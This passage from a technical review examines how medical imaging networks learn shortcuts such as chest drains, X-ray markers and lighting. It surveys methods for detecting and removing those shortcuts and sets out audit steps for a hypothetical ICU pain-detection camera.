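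1. Train a network to detect effusion, freeze it, and train a simple linear predictor of age on its last internal layer. The predictor's average error in years measures how strongly the network encodes age, with a smaller error meaning stronger encoding.
2. Add a second output for age and train the network on both tasks. Multiply the updates that come from the age output by a chosen number. A positive number makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less.
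3. Repeat this for 25 such numbers and five random starting points each, which gives 125 networks.
4. For each network, measure how much its error rates change with the patient's age. Leave out networks with an AUC below 0.8.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the age error from step 1 and the unfairness from step 4.

The measure of unfairness, called separation, comes from two curves fitted to the network's yes-or-no answers, which show how the chances of a correct detection and of a false alarm change with age. Separation is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring their direction. A value of 0.02 changes the odds by a factor of e^(0.02 × 10) = 1.22 per decade of age. Brown and colleagues describe this as a 22% difference in performance, but the detection rate can change by much less. If the network finds 80% of cases at one age, the odds are 4 to 1, and dividing them by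 1.22 gives a detection rate of about 77% for patients ten years older.

The ordinary effusion network, which had no age output, had an age error of 11.9 years. The error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. The effusion network had therefore encoded some information about age without being trained to do so.

To test whether the method could detect a shortcut, the researchers also made two altered versions of the training data. In one, they removed some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it, which made age a better predictor of effusion. In the other, they removed the age difference between patients with and without effusion.

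| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Average AUC | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Age predicts effusion | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | removed | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

A negative correlation means that networks that predicted age less accurately, and so encoded it more weakly, were fairer. This pattern was clearest with the training data in which age best predicted effusion. Networks trained on that data also had the highest AUC, as with the lighting shortcut.

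The experiment also gives unusually direct evidence that encoding a cue differs from using it. Brown and colleagues compared networks from the two altered datasets that encoded age about equally, with age-prediction errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average separation was 0.0016 (a difference of 1.6% per decade) in the 24 networks trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) in the 43 trained on data where age predicted effusion. A concept probe for age would have given nearly the same result for both groups, even though only the second had a serious problem.

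The final layer may not use information about age that is only a by-product of detecting something useful. For example, a pain network that detects skin creases will encode age to some extent, even if its output depends only on how the creases move.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether networks that detect an enlarged heart use race as a shortcut. The correlation was 0.469, which again indicated a shortcut. It is positive because they measured encoding by the AUC for predicting race, which is higher when encoding is stronger. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original one.

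The result for acne is less convincing. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other skin conditions, and the network was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. The correlation was −0.177 with a p-value of 0.075, so Brown and colleagues found no clear sign that a shortcut caused the difference. They suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different or being labelled less reliably in older people. But −0.177 is not far from the −0.224 that they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the acne result leaves the question open.

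ShorT tests a training method rather than a single trained network, and it detects a shortcut without measuring how much harm the shortcut does. It also requires every patient's age and enough patients of each age to estimate error rates. The UNBC archive has only 25 people, so a few of them would determine the slope of each curve.

### COVID-19 networks in a new hospital

An external test, which uses patients from another source, requires no image editing and no list of suspected cues. If a network's accuracy falls, as the shoulder-pain network's did on heat pain, something the network relied on has changed. In their audit of COVID-19 networks, DeGrave and colleagues also tried to find out what had changed.

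Many published COVID-19 networks were trained on data with the same flaw as the UNBC and web images used to train the pain detectors. All the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one source and all the others from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 X-rays in an online COVID-19 collection, many of them figures from scientific articles, and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. Their second dataset combined two collections from Spain's Valencia region, with 1,596 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 96,270 of others. They expected fewer shortcuts in this dataset because both collections came from the same region and research team.

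| Training data | AUC, held-out test | AUC, external test on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Online collection and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two Valencia collections | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing in one case and 60% in the other. Nine other network designs, including three developed specifically for COVID-19, also did much worse on the external data. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team trained and audited hundreds of networks because developers had published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves.

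Differences in labeling could also explain a drop like this. X-rays chosen for a scientific article probably show obvious disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. To check this, the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a gradient method, to make heatmaps, which suggested what the networks had used instead. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows printed on the published images, the bottom corners of the picture and the diaphragm.

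The researchers then trained a pair of image generators to make COVID-19-negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. At the same time, other networks learned to tell real images from generated ones, which forced the generators to change whatever distinguished the two groups. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness at the edges of the image. The COVID-19 networks reliably assigned the generated images to the class they had been made to resemble.

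This means the networks relied on at least some of what the generators changed. It doesn't show which changes mattered, because a generator alters the lungs and the markers together. The marker swaps provide evidence about the markers specifically, because they changed only that cue and had random patches for comparison. The heatmaps would have been weak evidence by themselves, because heatmaps often highlight cues that a network ignores.

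Zhang and colleagues later found an even larger drop. They trained one network on COVIDx, a public collection assembled from several sources, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. At Henry Ford, the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months. The COVIDx network's AUC fell from 1.00 on held-out data to 0.57–0.61 on three external datasets. The Henry Ford network had an AUC of 0.78 on held-out data and 0.75–0.79 on external data.

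### When both hospitals share the shortcut

An external test can miss a shortcut that both hospitals share, such as signs of a portable X-ray machine. Suppose a second hospital also performs most painful procedures in a bright room, so that the lighting indicates the right answer in 90% of its clips. The hypothetical classifier that follows the lighting would pass the external test with 90% accuracy and beat the classifier that uses only the face (80%).

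DeGrave and colleagues found cues of both kinds. The direction of the X-ray beam is a cue that fails in the other dataset. In the data from the online collection and the NIH, front-to-back X-rays made up 26% of images from the source with COVID-19 and 40% of those from the other source. In Valencia, the figures were 58.1% and 4.7%, so the association was reversed. A network that had learned this cue from one dataset would do worse on the other.

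In both datasets, however, patients with COVID-19 differed from those without it in the same way in their position in the picture, and a larger share of them were men. A network that used either cue would keep part of its external AUC without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

The evidence that the COVID-19 networks used position is fairly good, because moving the shoulders changed the score. The evidence that they used sex is weaker. The networks could be retrained to predict sex very accurately in both datasets, but this shows only that the cue was easy to learn, not that they had used it to detect COVID-19.

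Developers can reduce this risk by choosing an external hospital where the suspected cue is unrelated to the label or related to it in the opposite direction. For pain video, they would need to know the camera, room, lighting and procedure at each site. Two hospitals that follow the same research protocol are easy to compare but make a poor test, because the protocol may produce the same shortcut in both.

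Developers can run another check before they train anything, using the contrast and sharpness networks from Zhang and colleagues. The researchers first confirmed that each network had an AUC close to 0.5 on COVID-19 data without the suspected shortcut and close to 1 after they added it. They then used the networks to separate X-rays with and without COVID-19. On COVIDx, the AUC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, although neither network had been trained to detect COVID-19. On three other collections, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

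Researchers could train a similar network only on pain-free faces of varying sharpness, then use it to test whether sharpness separates "pain" from "no pain" in a pain dataset. If sharpness separated the labels in the same direction in both the training data and the external data, a good external result could not rule out that the pain network relied on sharpness.

### Worst-group accuracy and chest drains

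Developers who have recorded a suspected cue can also check each combination of cue and label in their own test data. For 1,000 clips from the hypothetical hospital, the accuracies would be:

| Group | Clips | Classifier that follows the lighting | Classifier that uses only the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, bright room | 475 | 100% | 80% |
| Pain, dim ward | 25 | 0% | 80% |
| No pain, dim ward | 475 | 100% | 80% |
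| No pain, bright room | 25 | 0% | 80% |
| All clips | 1,000 | 95% | 80% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. It is 0% for the classifier that uses the lighting and 80% for the one that uses the face. This measure correctly ranks the face classifier higher, although the lighting classifier has the higher average accuracy.

The groups that matter most tend to be small, which makes the accuracy measured in them uncertain. If a classifier is right for 20 of 25 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 93%. The lowest of several such estimates also tends to be too low. If a developer compares eight groups of 25 patients and the true accuracy is 80% in all of them, the worst group will typically score just under 70% by chance. Here too, the uncertainty depends more on the number of patients than on the number of clips.

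A low figure doesn't prove that a shortcut is responsible, either. Brown and colleagues point out that measures such as worst-group performance also vary with the overall quality of the network. A network that performs poorly for everybody also has low worst-group accuracy, so developers should report average accuracy as well.

Sometimes nobody has recorded the group that matters. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Sourget and colleagues credit Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) with showing that these drains affect how networks classify pneumothorax. DeGrave explains that looking at subgroups revealed that the networks relied on the drains, which are there because a doctor has already found the condition.

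Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) already have a chest drain, and a network detects only drains. It finds 80% of the cases but misses all 20 untreated patients, the only ones whose care the result could have changed. The overall figure doesn't show this failure. If the dataset records only "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", somebody has to look at the X-rays and note which patients have drains before the two groups can be compared.

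An external test is unlikely to reveal that a network relies on chest drains, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat a collapsed lung. Pain videos could contain similar cues, such as a pump delivering pain relief or a nurse leaning over the bed. A network that relied on these cues would recognise only the pain that staff had already noticed. To test for this, developers would need videos of patients whose pain staff had not yet treated.

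### Removing the image from models that also read text

Some newer models take both an image and a written question or case description. The simplest test of whether they need the image is to leave it out. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with six models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, called NEJM and JAMA after the medical journals. Each question combines a short case description with at least one medical image. The researchers also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Guessing would give 20% on these. The accuracies of three of the models were:

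| Model | NEJM, with and without image | JAMA, with and without image | 175 image-dependent questions, with and without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9%, 67.6% | 86.6%, 82.9% | 66.3%, 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%, 65.0% | 84.8%, 74.9% | 67.4%, 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9%, 67.0% | 84.8%, 82.7% | 61.7%, 37.7% |

A high score without the image may be legitimate on the full sets, because a good case description may be enough for a diagnosis. The 175 questions are a better test of whether a model relies on the image, since their text should contain no clue to the answer. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on them without images because it usually declined to answer, which is the safest response but would lower its place in a ranking by accuracy.

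To find the source of the correct guesses, Gu and colleagues then replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20%. The model had apparently used the familiar combination of options, perhaps because similar questions were in its training data. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy to 90.9%, as expected, because the wrong options no longer fit the picture.

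In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They read this as a sign that the model had learned to associate particular images with particular answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and got most of these questions wrong, so GPT-5 probably used the new image often, though not reliably. The new images may also have been harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

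In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with four models released in 2025 and six sets of questions, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On the 175 questions above, GPT-5 kept 57% of its accuracy, but only 38% of its advantage over the 20% expected from guessing: (37.7 − 20)/(66.3 − 20).

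Their most striking result avoids this difficulty. They took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the larger models that could process the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model was released a year before the questions, so it is unlikely to have memorised them before this training. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, so a high score on ReXVQA is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

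The wording of the test also affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Without that notice, models often described an image that did not exist. A developer who tells the model to guess may therefore underestimate how much it can do from the text.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, without the image, at least one of five models correctly answered 46.1% of questions from ten domains. That figure is hard to interpret without a chance baseline, because on questions with four options, at least one of five independent random guessers would be right 76% of the time. The gain from adding the image is more informative. It ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across domains, so a model may need the image in one domain and hardly need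 it in another.

A model that does well without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone can't show whether it does, and therefore compares each model's answers with and without the image. Replacing the image with one that calls for a different answer is a stronger test, because a model that uses the image has to change its answer.

For a pain system that reads nursing notes as well as video, developers could keep a patient's notes and substitute a video of someone whose pain is clearly different. If the pain score hardly changes, it comes from the notes. Developers should also run the system without video, since a ward camera will sometimes fail or point at an empty bed. The system should then report that it has no usable video instead of giving a score.

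## Removing a shortcut and checking that it is gone

Developers who find that a network relies on a shortcut can change the training data, the training method, or the trained network's output. Most repairs require knowing what the shortcut is, and many also require a record of which images contain it. A successful repair usually lowers accuracy on held-out data from the original hospital, because the shortcut works there. In the hypothetical hospital with the bright treatment room, a perfect repair would reduce accuracy from 95% to 80%.

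### Breaking the link in the data

The most direct fix is to film patients with and without pain in every room and with every camera. The lighting then matches the label only half the time, so relying on it doesn't reduce the training error. For COVID-19, DeGrave and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals collect and process training X-rays in the same way as those the system will later assess. They also suggest more specific labels, such as a numerical rating of the visible signs of disease. Action Unit scores would be comparable labels for pain video.

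If new recordings are impossible, developers can rebalance the old ones. The hypothetical hospital's 1,000 clips include 475 painful clips from the bright room and 25 from the dim ward, with the numbers reversed for pain-free clips. Using each clip in the two small groups 19 times brings all four groups to 475. Predictions based on lighting are then right half the time, while those based on the face are still right 80% of the time, so the best classifier uses only the face. But the 25 clips in a small group may show just three or four patients, whom a network could memorise. Rebalancing is also impossible if every painful clip came from the same room, because there are no painful clips from the other room to repeat.

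Cropping the picture to the face removes the bed rail without anyone having to record which clips contain one. But it leaves the lighting and any electrodes on the skin.

### Changing what training rewards

Group-robust optimisation (GroupDRO) leaves the data unchanged but minimises the error in the worst group instead of the average error. A classifier that relies on the lighting has a very high error on clips from the dim ward that show pain, so training concentrates on those clips. The method requires a record of the lighting in every training clip.

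Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids that requirement by training one network, then training a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. In the example, most of those would be clips with misleading lighting. In a real pain dataset, they would also include clips labelled "severe pain" in which the face doesn't move, and the extra weight on those could train the second network to rely on something other than the face.

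Another approach penalises the network for using the wrong part of the image. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested one such method, Right for the Right Reasons. It needs a mask marking the unwanted feature in each image, and it minimises:

total error = classification error + λ × (gradient inside the mask)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method can't handle a change in brightness, which has no location to mark.

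The penalty could also remove the shortcut from a heatmap while the network still depends on it. Suppose the pain score is 4 whenever a bed rail's brightness is above 0.5 and −2 whenever it is below. If the brightness is 0.9, changing it slightly doesn't affect the score, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. Removing the rail would still lower the score by 6. Real networks may seldom behave so neatly, but the example shows why developers need to check the repair by changing the image rather than relying on a gradient heatmap, which mostly repeats the measurement that training minimised.

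### Learning from a teacher trained on clean data

Boland and colleagues used a second network, the teacher, to keep the main network, the student, from relying on the shortcut. They trained the teacher on 20% of the images, without the artificial noise or squares they had added to the rest. They then trained the student on the other 80% to predict the labels and match the teacher's probabilities at several internal layers. Small classifiers attached to those layers produced the probabilities.

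For X-rays in which the shortcut matched the diagnosis 95% of the time during training, the gaps in the share of collapsed lungs found with and without the shortcut's help were:

| Training method | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| GroupDRO | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.702 |
| JTT | 0.982 | 0.946 | 0.673 |
| CutMix | 0.975 | 0.325 | 0.142 |
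| Teacher | 0.372 | 0.089 | 0.047 |

CutMix replaces part of each training image with a patch from another. This often separates a square from its label, but not noise, because noise covers every patch. The teacher reduced the student's reliance on all three shortcuts. Even when the noise had matched the diagnosis perfectly in training, the student's AUC on X-rays from another hospital was 0.733, compared with 0.461 after ordinary training and 0.737 for a network trained on clean images.

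Matching the teacher's internal layers made a large difference. When the student matched only the teacher's final output, the gap for perfectly predictive noise was 0.831. Matching five internal layers as well reduced it to 0.377. On skin images, a teacher trained on only 56 pictures reduced the gap substantially.

The comparison may be unfair to GroupDRO and JTT, because Boland and colleagues used recommended settings without adjusting them to the data. The teacher also had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in a hospital. The researchers had added the shortcuts themselves, so they knew that the teacher's images didn't contain them. In a hospital, somebody would have to recognise a real shortcut before choosing images without it. Even the teacher's X-rays may have been free only of noise and squares. If they included chest drains, the teacher could have learned to rely on drains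 and passed this on to the student.

### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Feature disentanglement divides a network's internal representation into two parts, one trained to predict the disease and the other to predict the shortcut. Training also penalises any statistical link between the parts. The method requires a shortcut label for every training image.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. One task was to detect effusion on X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Another was to detect drusen, deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. In training, the shortcut indicated the right label for 95% of images. In the hardest test, it indicated the wrong label for 95%. The results were:

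| Method | AUC, effusion | AUC, drusen | Sex identified from the disease part | Training time on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information (MINE) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |
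| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 min |

Adversarial training rewards the network for making the shortcut impossible to predict from its internal representation. Distance correlation measures whether pairs of images that are far apart in one part of the representation are also far apart in the other. MINE trains an extra network to estimate how much information one part contains about the other, which makes it slow.

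MINE and the combination of distance correlation with rebalancing performed best. The combination is more practical because it trained much faster. On the X-rays, though, rebalancing alone did nearly as well, since a difference of 0.01 is far smaller than the variation between training runs. The more complex methods helped more on the retinal scans, where rebalancing alone reached 0.90.

Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did badly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler reason may be that MMD measures whether two sets of values have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If both parts of the representation were exact copies of each other, MMD would be zero even though each part fully determined the other.

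The test with the reversed link is better evidence than the 67% accuracy in identifying sex after rebalancing, which doesn't prove that the disease prediction used sex. The gains were smaller when the link in training was weaker. On a third dataset of handwritten digits, the methods hardly helped until the shortcut was right for more than 85% of images.

### Correcting a finished network

Retraining a large network is expensive, and developers sometimes no longer have the original data. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, using a small dataset in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. This can work if the network still detects the target features but gives them too little weight.

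Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that even this may be unnecessary. They treat shortcut learning as a problem of prevalence, meaning how common the condition is in each group. If 95% of the clips from the bright room show pain, a well-calibrated network should give higher pain probabilities there. Its mistake is to carry that prevalence over to places where it doesn't apply. The remedy is to recalculate each group's probabilities as if pain were equally common in all groups:

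new odds = old odds × (odds of pain at the common prevalence) / (odds of pain in the group)

In the hypothetical hospital, a patient on the dim ward whose face indicates pain gets odds of 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. The odds of pain on that ward are 1 to 19. To adjust the patient's odds to a common prevalence of 50%, whose odds are 1, we divide them by the ward's odds. This gives 4/19 × 19 = 4, or a probability of 80%, which is the probability based on the face alone. The same calculation removes the influence of the lighting from every other clip.

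Kina and Petersen tested this on collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the shortcut. They fitted a separate correction curve for patients with and without drains, weighting the validation images so that the disease was equally common in both groups. The AUCs on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, were:

| Network and repair | Drain suggests the right answer | Drain suggests the wrong answer |
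|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, no repair | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet, last layer retrained | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| DenseNet, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, no repair | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP, recalibrated | 0.757 | 0.874 |

The researchers left the internal layers of MedSigLIP, a large pretrained medical model, unchanged. After recalibration, the model did better when the drain was misleading than when it was helpful. The correction may have gone too far, making the model treat a drain as evidence against a collapsed lung. But the test set had only 100 images, 50 for each AUC, so an AUC of 0.73 could easily be off by 0.1. The improvement from 0.226 to 0.73 is much too large to be explained by an error of that size.

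Recalibration normally can't improve how the network ranks patients within a group, a limit that these figures don't show. Everyone in a group shares the same curve, which normally rises steadily, so two patients who both lack a drain stay in the same order. The correction can still prevent missed cases, because it raises probabilities that were too low and brings more untreated patients above the alarm threshold.

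The method also requires knowing each new patient's group. A hospital will usually know which room a camera is in, but a person or another program has to look for a chest drain. Kina and Petersen's alternative requires this information only during training. It penalises differences in average score between patients with and without drains, separately for those with and without the disease. On another pretrained model, it reached AUCs of 0.773 and 0.890, compared with 0.731 and 0.895 for recalibration.

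### Reveal2Revise as a full loop

The repairs above start from a known shortcut. Reveal2Revise also covers the search for it and the check afterwards. Pahde and colleagues describe four steps, which developers repeat until the checks are satisfactory:

1. Look for unusual groups of heatmaps or internal activations within one class, and have a person with medical knowledge decide whether each group reflects a shortcut.
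2. Train a concept probe on a few images with the suspected artefact, use it to rank the other images, inspect the highest-ranked ones, correct the labels and train the probe again.
3. Suppress the artefact, for example with a penalty during training or by editing the internal activations.
4. Test the network again on images with and without the artefact.

Pahde and colleagues applied the loop to photographs of skin lesions, images from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. When they sorted ordinary heatmaps with spectral relevance analysis, they found black circles left by a microscope, but not rulers, which appear in different places. The rulers formed a group only when they sorted the relevance of internal neurons. Using the probes, they also found images with rulers or pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

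A search for unusual examples can miss a very common shortcut. When the researchers added a burst of constant signal to half of the heart recordings with one diagnosis, those recordings formed a large, ordinary-looking group. To identify the shortcut, the researchers needed another method, one that describes the typical ways the network predicts each class.

One way to suppress an artefact is to subtract its direction from the network's activations. Suppose the direction for "bed rail" is (0.6, 0.8) and an image produces activations of (5, 5). The amount in the rail direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If images without rails average 2, the method removes the extra 5 by subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves activations of (2, 1) and an amount of 2. But if the first neuron also responds to a lowered brow, the edit weakens that evidence too, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage.

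They reduced the damage by editing only images in which the probe detected the artefact. On clean images of the digestive tract, accuracy was 97% with this selective version and 83% when they edited every image. The selective version's results for artefacts that the researchers had added themselves were:

| Images and artefact | Accuracy without artefact | Accuracy with artefact | Remaining sensitivity in the concept test |
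|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black circle | 87% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 97% | 92% | 0.11 |
| Chest X-rays, extra brightness | 81% | 76% | 0.30 |

In the concept test, 0 means no sensitivity to the artefact and 0.5 is the maximum. On skin lesions, before the repair, adding the circle to every image reduced accuracy from 87% to 28% and raised the false-alarm rate for melanoma from 2% to 85%. After the repair, accuracy with the circle was 60%, so the repair clearly helped but recovered only a little over half of the lost accuracy.

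The concept test was misleading about which repair had worked best. It showed almost no sensitivity to the circle, which still lowered accuracy by 27 points, and much more sensitivity to brightness, which lowered it by only 5. The circle may have lowered accuracy partly by hiding image detail. Even so, a developer who checked only the internal activations would have considered the skin network repaired.

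### Another shortcut, another hospital

Removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. Suppose that a bed rail also indicates the right label in 90% of the hypothetical hospital's clips, independently of the lighting. While the network relies on the lighting, it has little error left to correct, so the gradient on the rail's weight is only 0.076. If the lighting is rebalanced from the start of training, the gradient is 0.40 for the rail and 0.30 for the face. The trained classifier would then pass every test for lighting but follow the rail whenever it conflicts with the face.

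The knee X-ray networks described earlier behaved this way when researchers blocked one cue. Müller and Berens also acknowledge that controlling one shortcut doesn't rule out others. So after removing a shortcut, developers have to test for it again and repeat the search for unknown ones.

A repair can also work at one hospital and fail at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using four diagnoses, several repair methods and many settings. They compared how often the networks missed a diagnosis in different groups of patients. When the task was to recognise a normal X-ray, they compared how often the networks wrongly labelled a patient healthy. For an enlarged heart, the rate of missed diagnoses in ordinary networks differed by about 20 percentage points between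 patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this gap with little change in AUC.

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from elsewhere. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC on the new data, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere much less reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the link was positive but weak. Some repairs do still work on new data, since the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age.

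Yang and colleagues found that the networks that encoded the least information about age, sex or race were often the fairest on new data. Developers can use this to choose between repaired networks before they have data from the next hospital, though it doesn't replace an external test.

Fairer networks could also give less reliable probabilities. In recognising normal X-rays, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration. Kina and Petersen's argument explains why. After the lighting correction, a painful-looking face in the bright room gets a probability of 80%, although about 99% of such patients in that hospital are in pain. Staff who read the score as the probability for their own hospital would underestimate how likely the patient is to be in pain.

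### Which repairs have been tried on pain

The experiments above with teachers, disentanglement, recalibration and Reveal2Revise used X-rays, skin photographs, other medical images and heart recordings, not pain data. Pain researchers have tried simpler repairs. Dai and colleagues found that adding pain-free UNBC frames did not help on the live camera, but replacing the pixels with Action Unit scores did.

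Many of the newer methods would be difficult to use on existing pain datasets. GroupDRO and rebalancing need patients in every combination of label and cue, and an archive with 25 people will often have only one or two in the rarest group, or none. A teacher model may be more realistic, because a hospital could film a few patients both in pain and comfortable, with the same camera and in the same bed. If the recordings also varied the order and time of day, they would contain few of the usual shortcuts. Only an experiment could show whether a teacher trained on so few faces would learn to recognize pain or just those people's expressions.

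The closed-eyes shortcut needs a different repair, because closed eyes are sometimes a sign of pain. Subtracting "closed eyes" from the activations would reduce false alarms for sleeping patients, but the model could then miss pain in someone squeezing their eyes shut. A better repair would be to add training recordings of comfortable patients sleeping or resting with their eyes closed, labelled as pain-free. Training would then favour features that distinguish pain from rest, such as tightened eyelids or a lowered brow. Developers would have to check that the score stays low for new sleeping patients and still rises when patients close their eyes in pain.

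## What to verify before a pain system is used on patients

Suppose an intensive-care unit wants to use a camera over each bed to alert a nurse when the patient appears to be in pain. Many of the patients have a breathing tube and are sedated, so they can't say whether an alert is right. The hospital needs several tests, because no single test can establish that the system responds to pain. It should check the labels and the data split first, because a fault in either makes every later result hard to interpret.

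*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a general procedure for such checks, adapted from a method that Raji and colleagues designed for internal audits of AI systems. Auditors define the intended use, map how the system and the care around it could fail, collect documents and data, run tests, and then decide whether use can continue. Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it by a flawed process, because this indicates a high risk of future errors, so a shortcut is a fault under their definition even when accuracy is high.

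For the pain camera, the procedure can take the form of nine steps, from writing down the target to monitoring after launch.

### Missed pain and needless drugs

The hospital first writes down what an alert means, which cues the camera may use, and what staff will do when one sounds. *Deep Learning-Based Pain Classifier Based on the Facial Expression* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier for intensive-care patients in Taiwan, built using the facial part of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool. Nurses score a relaxed face 0, a tense face 1 and a grimace 2. A classifier trained on these labels predicts a nurse's score, which is a narrower target than pain.

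The permitted cues would be movements of the brow, eyelids, nose and mouth. The forbidden cues would be the tube, the tape that holds it, the drug pump, the lighting and the staff at the bedside. The document also has to name the patients the system can't assess. Someone who has received a muscle relaxant can't grimace, so the system would detect no pain however much the patient felt.

Missed pain is common enough to justify the effort. Wu and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of intensive-care patients have moderate to severe pain at rest and 80% have pain during procedures. They link increasing pain to anxiety, delirium and poor outcomes, and note that severe pain can be a sign that the illness is getting worse.

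The harm of a false alarm depends on how staff respond. A nurse who only checks on the patient loses a few minutes. If staff give an opioid or deepen sedation, the patient may breathe more weakly and need the ventilator for longer. The drug also relaxes the face, so the system would then give a lower pain score, as if the treatment had worked.

These harms determine how sensitive the alarm should be. An alert is worth giving when the probability of pain exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm of a false alarm and M is the harm of missed pain. If missing an episode is ten times as bad as a needless bedside check, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If staff give an opioid after every alert, and a needless dose is half as bad as missed pain, the threshold rises to 33%. The weights are matters of judgement, but they depend on what staff do after an alert, so the hospital needs to decide that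 before choosing a threshold. Using alerts to prompt a bedside assessment is much safer than using them to prompt a dose.

Liu and colleagues recommend ranking the possible failures with failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. Auditors score each failure for severity, frequency and how likely staff are to notice it in time. Those who audited a hip-fracture detector scored only severity and frequency, each from 1 to 4, because staff could not easily detect most of the errors. On that scale, missed pain in a paralysed patient might score 9 (severity 3 × frequency 3), and a false alarm during mouth care 4 (severity 1 × frequency 4). The scores are only for setting priorities, and Liu and colleagues warn against using them to measure safety or to set a cut-off for acceptable risk.

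Deployment should stop here if staff can't agree on the target or the response, or if most of the unit's patients can't show pain on their faces. Even if staff do agree, the network may not follow what they agreed on.

### Comparing the cues with the labels

The developers then check how well each recorded cue predicts the label by itself. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between its frequency in painful and pain-free clips. A hypothetical unit might find:

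| Cue | Painful clips with the cue | Pain-free clips with the cue | AUC of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 80% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Surgical ward | 55% | 45% | 0.55 |
| Filmed by day | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Deep sedation | 10% | 40% | 0.65, if its absence predicts pain |

Several weak cues can add up to a strong one, so the developers should also train a simple classifier on all the recorded cues and test it on new patients. If the classifier reached an AUC of 0.80 and the camera system reached 0.82, the camera system would have shown almost no advantage over the patient's chart.

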